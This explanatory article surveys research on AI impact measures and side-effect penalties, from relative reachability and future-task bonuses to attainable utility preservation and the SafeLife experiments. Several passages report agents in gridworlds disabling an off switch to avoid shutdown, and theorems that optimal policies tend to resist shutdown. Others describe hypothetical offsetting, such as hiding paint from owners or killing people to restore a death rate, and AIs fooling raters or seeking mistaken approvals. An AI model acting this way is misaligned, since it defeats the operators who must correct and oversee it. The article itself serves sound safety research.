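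An agent with no penalty did well in two of the three environments, sushi and vase, so those results show only which penalties cause bad behavior. The box result is the only one that shows a penalty removing it. λ was also chosen using the hidden score, which favors the penalties, since a designer who could look up that score wouldn't need a penalty. The tests didn't include the door example, where the stepwise baseline fails.

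A fourth environment let the agent disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. Under relative reachability with the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch, because staying on only adds to the states it can reach and the penalty ignores gains. When the researchers penalized gains as well as losses, the agent left the switch alone. They note that penalizing gains also makes it harder for an agent to improve anything.

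### Keeping later tasks possible

Side effects matter in the 2020 paper because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore assume that a second task, drawn at random, follows the current one. Each possible task is to reach one particular state of the world, and it is worth γ^N if the agent needs N steps to get there. The agent receives a bonus equal to the average value of these tasks, multiplied by a weight that serves the same purpose as λ.

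On its own, this bonus encourages the agent to interfere. Suppose a world has two states, food on the table and food eaten, and a person will eat the food if the agent does nothing. If the agent stops the person, both states remain reachable, so the agent can still do a future task that needs the food eaten or one that needs it uneaten. With γ = 0.99, stopping the person gives the agent a larger bonus unless the first task is at least 100 times as likely as the second.

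To remove this incentive, the researchers add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real agent earns the reward only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the task is worth γ^max(N, N′). In the food example, the person eats the food under the baseline policy, so the reference agent never reaches the state with the food uneaten. A future task with that state as its goal is therefore worth nothing whatever the real agent does, so the agent gains nothing by taking the food away.

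The larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, so the real agent's bonus can't exceed γ^N′. The agent gets exactly γ^N′ by following the baseline policy, so an agent with no task reward has no reason to depart from that policy.

The proof covers only environments without randomness. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere with the visitor in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. It would need to know which case it is in, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulation.

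The 2020 paper shows that in deterministic environments, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The loss on each task is γ^N′ − γ^max(N, N′), which equals max(γ^N′ − γ^N, 0), the term that relative reachability averages. The paper also adds a justification for the formula and a proof about interference. The method still counts the intended effect as change, and its measure still saturates when many things break.

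The experiments used the sushi restaurant, the box, a vase standing on the shortest path to a goal, and two puzzles where the agent collects coins and can push boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. For comparison, some agents received a bonus for being able to return to the starting state. The table shows the average number of interferences (sushi) or side effects (the rest) per episode. "Exact" agents calculated the future-task bonus in full for a sample of ten tasks, and "learned" agents estimated it with a small neural network.

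| Bonus | Sushi | Vase on path | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks without baseline, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

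The return-to-start bonus failed whenever the task was irreversible. Coins disappear when collected, so the agent lost the whole bonus after taking the first one and then had no reason to be careful with the boxes. The baseline cut interference from 1 to 0 for exact agents and from 0.64 to 0.05 for learned ones. The neural network was much less reliable at preventing side effects, and in the three-box puzzle the agent ruined about one box in three.

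The researchers gave the bonus the highest weight that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of it for the learned agents. This is more realistic than the method in the earlier experiments, because a designer can check the task reward without a hidden score. None of the five environments tests for offsetting, although the method uses the baseline that encourages it.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, objected that a robot walking through a museum would need a future task for every statue. The method has these tasks in principle, because it counts every possible state as a goal, but the agents sampled only ten tasks, which would miss most of a museum. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the bonus depends on the agent's *own* ability to do later tasks. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key loses almost none of its own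 options, even if everyone else is shut out.

### Objections to the baselines and the measures

To prevent offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the designer keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, for example with a point for every moment the vase is intact. The agent would then lose more reward by undoing the task than it would avoid in penalties. Lindner and colleagues give three reasons why this isn't enough. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to outweigh the penalty on side effects in the rewarded states. Second, many tasks have no moment of completion, since the agent receives reward bit by bit. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being switched off.

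One proposal uses a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. Everything the goal causes would count as a consequence of the task, and the agent would have no incentive to undo it. The agent could still undo its other effects. For example, an agent tasked with rescuing a vase would leave the vase alone afterwards but close a door it had opened along the way. The proposal is only a plan for research, and it needs both a correct graph and a task with a definite goal state.

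Lindner and colleagues also object that a rollout assumes the agent takes one action and then does nothing forever. An agent that is about to jump is therefore penalized for a fall, because the simulation doesn't let it land properly. They recommend simulating what the agent would do next. That would also help with the door, since an agent that planned to close it would not be penalized for the vase when it opened the door.

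These penalties compare single courses of events rather than probabilities, so chaos affects them too. This matters little if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, trigger chaotic effects, because a high penalty on those actions hardly restricts the agent. But if ordinary movement triggers them, either the agent stays still or λ must be set so low that the penalty no longer prevents real damage.

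Their most important objection is that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. They describe an AI that runs a chemical plant, where the penalty is proportional to the mass of waste. Suppose one reaction gives off 100 kg of oxygen, another gives off 20 kg of poison, and both yield the same amount of product. The agent picks the poisonous reaction at every penalty weight λ above zero, until λ is so high that the plant shuts down. A penalty on change also discourages good side effects. If the plant could capture carbon dioxide at no cost, most people would want it to, but the agent would be penalized for the difference.

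A designer can include values in the measure by choosing which future tasks or states count, and how much. Lindner and colleagues accept this, but point out that making these choices well for every possible state is the same kind of problem as writing the reward correctly. Amodei and colleagues had suggested learning the penalty from many tasks, since different jobs tend to share the same bad side effects. That would spread the work of getting the values right over many agents, but someone would still have to provide the examples.

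Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object to using these methods outside a simulation. The agent has to learn what is reachable by exploring, so the penalty isn't reliable when the agent first acts in the real world, and a powerful agent could do irreparable harm at that point. The methods also assume that the agent can see the complete state of the world. This problem should be worst for the future-tasks method, because the agent has to simulate the reference agent from the start, and its errors accumulate for the whole episode. Schimpf and Fluri support these objections with arguments, not experiments. The published tests don't contradict them, since researchers ran those tests in small, fully visible worlds. The exact version of relative reachability compares all pairs of states, and Krakovna and colleagues call it intractable for anything more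 complex than a gridworld.

### Tests since 2025

Recent work still uses the same components. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes attainable utility preservation much as researchers did in 2019, with a designated baseline action, a penalty on differences from it and an adjustable λ. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how such a penalty works when the right action is destructive.

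One study uses six gridworlds inspired by a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats, some of which have a person inside, but the task reward doesn't depend on the vats or the person. The penalty uses the stepwise inaction baseline and measures how much an action reduces the rewards the agent could still earn under randomly generated goals.

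In the simplest layout, an empty vat stood on the shortest path. The agent left 4% of vats intact without the penalty and 99.5% with it. When the researchers put a person in the vat, the agent without the penalty rescued them in 98.7% of episodes, but only because it was taking the shortcut. The agent with the penalty rescued them in 0.3% of episodes, and it rescued almost nobody in the three other layouts with a trapped person.

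The penalty worked by its own standard, because smashing the vat is an irreversible change and doing nothing isn't. The person stays trapped in the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving them there. The task reward couldn't outweigh the penalty for smashing the vat, because the designers had deliberately left the rescue out of the reward.

Tong and colleagues got the agent to rescue people by adding a bonus for improving the trapped person's situation, measured with the same random goals. The rescue rate rose above 99% in all four layouts with a trapped person. The penalty was still useful where all the vats were empty. But where someone was trapped, the agent with both the penalty and the bonus spared about as many vats as the agent with the bonus alone. In the layout designed to reward a careful detour, it spared slightly fewer, 52% against 56%.

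## Can intended effects be told apart from side effects without a full account of human values?

In the vat experiment, the agent rescued people reliably only after Tong and colleagues added their own judgment that a trapped person is worth helping. Yudkowsky had hoped for a limit that needs very few such judgments, but his example of the pink cars shows why such a limit is hard to achieve.

### Painting all cars pink

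Suppose the AI has to paint every car pink while changing as little else as possible. When the owners see their cars, they will know the color has changed. Whoever ordered the paint job presumably wants that, along with any benefit the pink cars were supposed to bring. But the owners' new knowledge counts as change, because nobody painted the cars in the baseline world.

If the measure includes consequences like this one, the AI can lower its penalty by obscuring people's vision so they don't notice the paint. An AI that cured cancer could likewise return the death rate to its baseline by killing as many people as it had saved. In these cases, offsetting defeats the purpose of the task.

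The designer could instead exempt everything that follows from the completed task. Then the AI could use paint made of self-replicating pink nanomachines without being penalized, because the replication is also a consequence of the paint job.

The obvious difference between the two consequences is that people don't mind owners noticing their cars, but do mind nanomachines consuming the biosphere. But a designer who could make that distinction for every possible consequence would already know which outcomes are bad, and could limit them directly.

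The causal-graph proposal that Lindner and colleagues discuss, which exempts whatever the goal state causes, can handle this case if the graph is detailed enough. Owners notice because the cars are pink, whereas the nanomachines replicate because of what the paint contains. A graph with separate entries for the paint's color and contents would exempt the noticing and still penalize the replication, while one with a single entry for "painted" would exempt both. Even the more detailed graph would exempt any harm that the color itself causes, such as crashes that happen because drivers no longer recognize police cars.

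### Do most ways of doing the task share the good consequences?

Yudkowsky suggested a test that might separate the two consequences without judging either of them. Most ways of painting a car pink result in the owner noticing, but replicating machinery is an unusually large consequence for a paint job. A measure could therefore exempt the consequences that most ways of doing the task share and penalize the rest.

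He doubted that anyone could say rigorously what "most" means here. If we count brushing, spraying, dipping, wrapping and nanomachines as one method each, only one in five involves nanomachines. If we count each detailed design separately, there might be a billion workable nanomachines for every workable spray gun, and most ways of painting a car would end in disaster. The designer could give more weight to methods that people are likely to use, but the test would then depend on a model of human behavior.

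Yudkowsky's other objection concerns an AI that has to shut down a nuclear plant, where most ways of doing so release a little radioactivity. We would want the AI to err on the side of releasing none. But if the measure penalizes any departure from the typical consequences, it penalizes an unusually clean shutdown. If it penalizes only larger consequences than usual, a clean shutdown scores no better than a typical one, so the AI has no reason to take extra care.

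The clean shutdown and the hidden paint job are alike in that each lacks a consequence that most ways of doing the task would have. To encourage the first and discourage the second, the designer has to specify that radiation leaks are bad and that owners should know the color of their cars. The test might still catch the replicating paint, given a sensible way of counting, but it can't replace all value judgments.

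Yudkowsky didn't think this would make impact measures useless. A task may have only a few further consequences worth allowing, and operators could approve those and have the AI minimize all other effects. For a cancer cure, the approved consequences might include people noticing that they feel healthier and a larger population using more resources.

### Can a measure be free of values?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, is skeptical that the limited task is easier to specify. Her example is putting a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. She argues that "undesirable side effects" is a complex and unnatural concept, whereas "the utility function of a given agent" is a natural one that should have a fairly short mathematical description. An AI that works out what people want might therefore be easier to build, even though the strawberry task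 sounds much simpler.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows the human utility function. Developers would have to extract people's preferences about unfamiliar outcomes from data gathered while the AI was still weak, and a stronger AI could fool the people who rate its results. Kosoy answered that an AI could identify the agents that existed before it started running and infer their goals from how they work rather than from their ratings. Her argument gives good reason to doubt that "undesirable side effects" has a short definition. It gives less reason to expect that learning all human values will be easier, because something with a short definition can still be hard to learn.

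Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, described the problem in 2019 as a conflict between three aims. An impact measure should be objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values; safe, meaning that it prevents every catastrophe; and useful, meaning that the AI can still do worthwhile things. Shah thinks it is hard to achieve all three, and that researchers working on impact measures have concentrated on objectivity and safety and usually written little about usefulness.

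This conflict was expected but not proved. The reason to expect it is that if a cure and an epidemic change the world by the same measured amount, any limit that rules out the epidemic also rules out the cure. An objective measure can avoid this only if some value-free property happens to distinguish good changes from bad ones, and reversibility failed to do so in the omelette and vase examples.

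One response is to give up on an objective measure and accept one that requires some knowledge of human values, as long as it requires less than learning everything people want would. Skeptics reply that once people have supplied enough information for a good measure, the designer could use that information to set the AI's goal and drop the limit. Which side is right depends on how much information the measure would require. Researchers have tried three ways of getting this information, all in small simulated worlds.

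### Asking which features may change

The most direct way to tell intended effects from side effects is to ask the user. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world as a list of features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. Some features are free to change, some are locked, and the rest are unknown. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. It can change the free features without limit, so the intended effect can be as large as the task requires.

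In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of an office. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Two slower routes involve moving a box and opening a door, and the slowest goes around the boxes but still requires opening the door. The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, open the door or move the boxes, which might contain something fragile.

Asking about every feature would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which questions could matter. It plans as if it could change every unknown feature, and the best plan dirties the carpet. It then treats the carpet as off-limits and plans again, which gives a route that requires changing one of the boxes and the door. It repeats this with different combinations of features off-limits until the plans change no new features. In the office, the robot only needs to consider asking about the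 carpet, two boxes and one door. It never asks about the third box, because it would have no reason to move that box whatever the user allowed.

If the user will answer only k questions, the robot chooses the set of questions with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose its only permitted route takes 10 minutes, the carpet route would take 3 and the door route 6, and it may ask one question. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that only the door was free. The robot then takes 10 minutes when asking about the door would have let it take 6, so its regret is 4 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that only the carpet was free, and its regret is 7 minutes. The robot therefore asks about the carpet.

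Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a 6×6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot received no penalty for crossing a carpet and a penalty of up to 1 point for each cell of bare floor, and it always had a route that avoided the carpets. It could ask one question, about k carpets. The method found the same questions as an exhaustive search in less time. A faster, greedy method often did as well when k was small, but fell behind as k grew. The trials measured the quality of the questions but couldn't test the robot's safety, because the researchers built it never to change a feature without permission.

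The guarantee covers only the features on the list, and the method assumes that the robot has a complete model of its world. If a feature is missing, the robot can't ask about it and has no reason to leave it alone. For example, leaving a door open may let the cat escape. If the list includes the door but not the cat, the robot may ask whether it can leave the door open, and a user who thinks of the cat will say no. If the list includes neither, the robot may leave the door open without asking.

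For the pink cars, the owners' knowledge would be one of the unknown features. Every ordinary way of painting a car changes what its owner knows, so the AI would start with no permitted plan. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have the agent ask as few questions as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. If the AI asked whether owners may notice the change, a single "yes" would permit ordinary paint. The replicating paint would stay off limits as long as the list of features includes something the nanomachines would change.

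The method also relies on the user answering correctly. Yudkowsky warned that an AI with a procedure for getting consequences approved might look for ones that its programmers would approve by mistake. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could calculate an ordinary impact penalty and, when it is high, ask the designer for feedback instead of subtracting the penalty from its reward. This could reveal a change that nobody had thought to put on a list of permissions, as long as the impact measure registers it.

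### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

People also reveal preferences without answering any questions. If someone has been walking around a room for months and the vases are still standing, that person probably cares about vases. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019).

The robot starts with a list of features and gives each an unknown weight, which is positive for things people want and negative for things they don't. It assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the environment for T steps before it arrived. Alice usually chose actions that served her preferences but sometimes made mistakes. For any set of weights θ, the robot can calculate

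P(s₀ | θ),

the probability that Alice would have left the world in the state s₀ in which the robot found it. The calculation adds up every possible past that ends in s₀. The robot then looks for the weights that make this probability as high as possible, with a mild preference for small weights. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to the reward the designer specified and plans for the total.

An intact vase can be strong evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose, as a simplification, that she would break the vase on half of her trips across the room if she didn't care about it, and on 2% of them if she did. After five trips, the vase has about a 3% chance of being intact if she doesn't care and a 90% chance if she does, so an intact vase is about 29 times as likely if she cares. The robot can learn much less from a carpet, since it would look the same either way.

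Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others. One used only the specified reward, one penalized any change in the features, and one was relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
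| Apple picking | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, task includes the train | succeeds | partly | partly | succeeds |
| Batteries, task omits the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The battery tests bear most directly on the difference between intended effects and side effects. A toy train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and used batteries are never replaced. Alice started with two batteries, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is running. In the harder version, the designer rewards the robot only for standing at a door. Both penalties discourage using the last battery, so the train stops. Without being told that keeping the train running is a welcome side effect, the robot that infers preferences concludes that Alice was willing to use a battery for this, and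 it delivers the last one before returning to the door.

The method succeeded in five of the six tests, but the researchers designed these environments to show its properties, so the score doesn't predict how often it would work elsewhere. It failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave the vase a weight near zero and broke it. When the robot wasn't told where Alice had started, it considered pasts in which she could have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase.

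The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of how long Alice was there. If the estimate is too short, the robot learns little and mostly follows the specified reward. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to leave alone, because a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoided breaking it. But the robot underestimates how much she cared about what she was trying to do, since two apples in a basket after 100 steps suggest that she didn't care much about apples.

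The researchers wrote the list of features by hand, and the robot can't infer a weight for any feature they left out. Even with a complete list, it would miss some preferences. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the robot can't infer that preference from the oxygen's presence. Shah and colleagues say this hardly matters for household robots but may become important for more capable systems.

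The inferred preferences usually favor keeping the world as it is, which conflicts with any task meant to change it. In a city with few pink cars, the method could infer that people prefer other colors and count that against the paint job. Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's task from the conditions she respects while doing it, such as not breaking vases, and having the robot adopt only the conditions. Comparing several people might make this possible, since their tasks would differ while the conditions stayed the same. The published algorithm instead adds the inferred reward to the task reward, and the researchers tuned the balance between them.

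### Learning a separate penalty for side effects

An agent can also learn from feedback on its actions after deployment. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) leave the task reward unchanged and have the agent learn a second function that predicts how much people will object to each action.

The designer also sets a slack δ, the most task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects. The agent works out the best result it could achieve on the task, then chooses the policy with the lowest predicted side-effect penalty among those that come within δ of that result. Suppose pushing a box across a rug takes 10 minutes and dirties the rug, while going around it takes 14. The agent goes around if the slack is at least 4 minutes and otherwise pushes the box across the rug.

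The slack limits the loss on the task but not the damage, the reverse of an impact cap. If avoiding the damage would mean a larger loss than the slack allows, the agent causes the damage. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. The designer can calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by comparing the best task result with and without the harmful actions. If the agent can't do the task without those actions, no slack is large enough to prevent the side effects.

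Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, tested several kinds of feedback on 15×15 grids. In one environment, an agent drove to a goal. The agent lost 1 point for each move at high speed and 2 for each move at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed splashed water, with a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby. The agent didn't know about the splashing penalties at first.

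Roughly 500 answers about randomly chosen actions were enough to reduce the penalties substantially, whether people gave the exact penalty or just disapproved of every harmful action. Correcting the agent during a drive took even fewer examples, but someone had to watch it all the time. Demonstrations were less reliable, because the agent learned nothing about situations that the demonstrator never entered. Avoiding the side effects required fairly little slack, typically within 15% of the task's expected cost.

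For comparison, the researchers subtracted a learned side-effect penalty from the task reward, as an ordinary impact penalty does. This method performed poorly with every amount of feedback, but it did much better with a perfect model of the side effects, sometimes coming close to the best possible result. So part of the difficulty was learning which effects were bad, not only weighing them against the task.

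Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested what happens when a feature is missing. In the box-pushing environment, they removed the floor type from the agent's description of the world, leaving only whether it was pushing the box. People objected when the agent pushed the box across a rug but not across bare floor, and the agent couldn't tell the two apart. In the driving environment, they removed the puddles and pedestrians. The agents became worse at avoiding side effects in both cases. However, contradictory feedback about what looks like the same action can at least alert a designer that something is missing, a warning the other two methods don't give.

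In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) later applied the same approach to side effects that come from interactions between several agents. Their agents learn from human feedback and can give up only a set amount of task performance to avoid side effects. In two simulated environments, agents that worked together to avoid side effects did better than agents that didn't.

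When an agent can't represent what it is damaging, a person can change the environment instead. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a procedure in which the agent shows some of the routes it plans to take. The person estimates the damage, chooses a change such as removing the rug or moving a table, and weighs the reduction in damage against the drawbacks of the change. The agent then plans again, and the person keeps the change only if the agent can still do its task within the slack and the damage has fallen. Changing the environment can also prevent side effects that no route would avoid, such as damage to a rug that covers the entire floor.

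## Would it be better to limit the agent's gain in power?

Asking users, inferring preferences and learning from feedback all work poorly when the agent's description of the world omits the thing it damages. Alex Turner's *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures how much an action changes the agent's power, meaning roughly what it could achieve, rather than how much the world has changed.

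The method in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) is based on how designers work. A designer writes a goal, watches the agent pursue it, notices a mistake and corrects the goal. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, it does little harm, because the designer can redirect it. If it breaks an expensive machine, correcting the goal doesn't repair the machine. Nobody knows what the corrected goal will be, but a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue a range of goals will therefore probably keep its ability to pursue the right one.

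### The penalty

The designer chooses a set of *auxiliary goals*, which the agent never pursues. They can be random. In the first experiments, each one gave every state of a small world a random reward between 0 and 1. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then did its best to achieve goal i. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of γ per step. The penalty adds up the differences from doing nothing:

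Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, null action)|.

To make the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant, the designer divides this by Scale(s), the sum of Q_i(s, null action) over all the goals. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for its actual task. The comparison uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so the agent pays for each action once.

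Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals and can take a shortcut that spills paint or a longer, careful route:

| Action | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 |
| Careful route | 9.8 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 |

The scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 4/20 = 0.134 for the shortcut and 0.0134 for the careful route. If the reward is 0.10 for the shortcut and 0.05 for the careful route, their net scores are about −0.03 and 0.04. Doing nothing scores 0, so the robot takes the careful route.

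The shortcut makes the third goal easier to achieve, and the robot receives a penalty for that too. The penalty covers gains because, as Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test illustrated, a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, which would stop people from correcting it.

### Large effects and small changes

A limit on power could allow a large intended effect. Suppose a medical agent sends doctors the formula for a drug, and they cure 100,000 people with it. If the auxiliary goals concern the money and computers that the agent controls, the cure hardly affects its ability to achieve them, and the penalty is close to zero. Now suppose the agent copies a file of passwords that will be out of reach a moment later. Almost nothing in the world has changed, but if the agent's expected score on each of three auxiliary goals rises from 5 to 9, the penalty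 is 12, which is then divided by a scale of 15. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.54 of reward, more than half the value of a task worth 1.

The cure is cheap only because of the choice of auxiliary goals. Random goals that cover the whole world would include some that reward illness, and the cure would make those harder to achieve if the agent could reach the patients at all. With goals like these, the penalty depends heavily on whether the agent can undo its work. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a bound for changes that the agent can both make and reverse with certainty. If each direction takes at most k steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the change can't alter the agent's prospects on any goal by more than

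(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an agent's prospects on one goal can be worth up to 100, and a change that takes ten steps to reverse alters them by at most 9.6. An agent that could easily repaint a car would therefore incur only a small penalty for painting it pink. This limit doesn't apply to an irreversible cure, so the penalty for one could be much larger.

### Why Turner puts power first

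Turner described two purposes for impact measures in a comment on Vika's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). One is to stop highly capable AI systems from seeking power in ways that lead to catastrophe. The other is to discourage unwanted side effects, such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He concentrates on the first because he thinks preventing side effects is hopeless without also preventing power-seeking, at least for a superhuman agent.

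Turner's theorems on power-seeking help explain this order. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that in a range of decision problems, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. Roughly, shutdown leaves an agent with one outcome while staying active leaves it with many, so for most goals the best outcome requires staying active. An agent that resists shutdown would also resist a designer who wanted to correct its treatment of vases.

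Turner also expects that avoiding side effects requires more information about human values than preventing power-seeking. To avoid side effects, someone has to tell the agent that cats and pigeons differ in value. The agent also has to avoid breaking a vase on the other side of the planet, even though this would hardly affect what the agent itself could achieve. If there is a clean way to prevent power-seeking, Turner thinks it won't need such details. This is a more modest hope than Yudkowsky's simple definition of "few effects", since it covers only one kind of effect.

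Koen Holtman, who has also worked on impact measures, replied that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with conflicting goals share an environment, so he wanted models with at least two players. Turner answered that the simplest workable design only has to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself. Such a design would restrain an AI that accumulates resources, but not one that weakens everybody else, like the robot that locks a door and keeps the key.

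### The gridworld experiments

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points on a hidden score if it caused a particular side effect. It spent 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each learning how well it could achieve 30 random auxiliary goals. The main AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A simpler version learned only by trial and error.

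| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, learning only | AUP, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Disabling the off switch | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes | passes |

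These results don't show that measuring how well the agent could achieve goals works better than measuring which states it can reach. The tested version of relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. When the researchers gave AUP the inaction baseline, it also put the vase back, and when they made it count only losses, it also disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's design choices. They say AUP is more practical because it needs one set of estimates per auxiliary goal, whereas relative reachability compares every pair of states. Five random goals were enough in the crate test.

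The penalty strength λ had an upper limit of 1, above which the agent never finished. Reaching the goal square ended the episode, so the agent could earn nothing more on any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore equal to the scale, and finishing was worth 1 − λ.

Only the off-switch test bears directly on power, and the version that learned by trial and error failed it. The episode ended unless the agent disabled the switch within its first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, even though doing so prevents the agent's shutdown. The planning agent faced a much larger penalty because it used inaction rollouts, in which it left the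 switch alone and the episode ended.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) later tested the argument about correcting the goal. An agent acted for ten steps before learning its true goal. Its score combined the reward it had earned under that goal with the most it could still earn. The researchers tried 1,000 random true goals in two of the gridworlds. In the crate world, the AUP agent scored higher than an agent with no penalty on 780 of them. In the world with the person, it did better on only 493, and the median difference in score was about zero. The researchers didn't know why the results differed.

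They also proved that an agent waiting to learn its true goal should balance its expected reward now against its average ability to pursue the possible goals. This supports preserving options, but under the same formula a gain in ability is good. They warn that such an agent might prevent people from correcting it. So the theory explains why AUP should count losses, but the reason to count gains is still the need to keep control of the agent.

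The researchers couldn't distinguish these purposes in the two worlds. In another test, they removed the absolute value from the penalty, so that the agent was penalized for gains in ability and rewarded for losses. It behaved exactly as it had under AUP. Turner and colleagues also point out that someone could have a formula for the right motives without knowing how to train an AI to have them.

### The SafeLife experiments

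According to *SafeLife 1.0*, AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. The 2020 experiments were an attempt to do this in SafeLife, which is based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. SafeLife has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. The agent earned reward for building gray patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns didn't affect its reward, and the researchers measured side effects by comparing the final green cells with those that would have existed without the agent.

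Random rewards for billions of states would have been too hard to learn, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned from these observations to compress each game screen into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent spent a million steps learning how high it could make the number, then trained on its actual task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

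The main comparison was with PPO, a standard training algorithm, without any penalty. Another agent paid for every cell that differed from the starting state. For most tasks the table shows results after 5 million training steps, and for the task with more green cells after 6 million:

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | Agent that paid for every changed cell |
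|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal | far fewer side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward |

AUP therefore reduced side effects on all four tasks, though only moderately on two. The simpler penalty often prevented more of them, but the world was static in the first three tasks, so penalizing every changed cell was nearly the same as penalizing the measured side effects. In the fourth task, new cells kept appearing, and the agent with the simpler penalty wandered around and usually earned nothing. AUP did better in this changing world, which is the kind of setting where a penalty on all change works worst.

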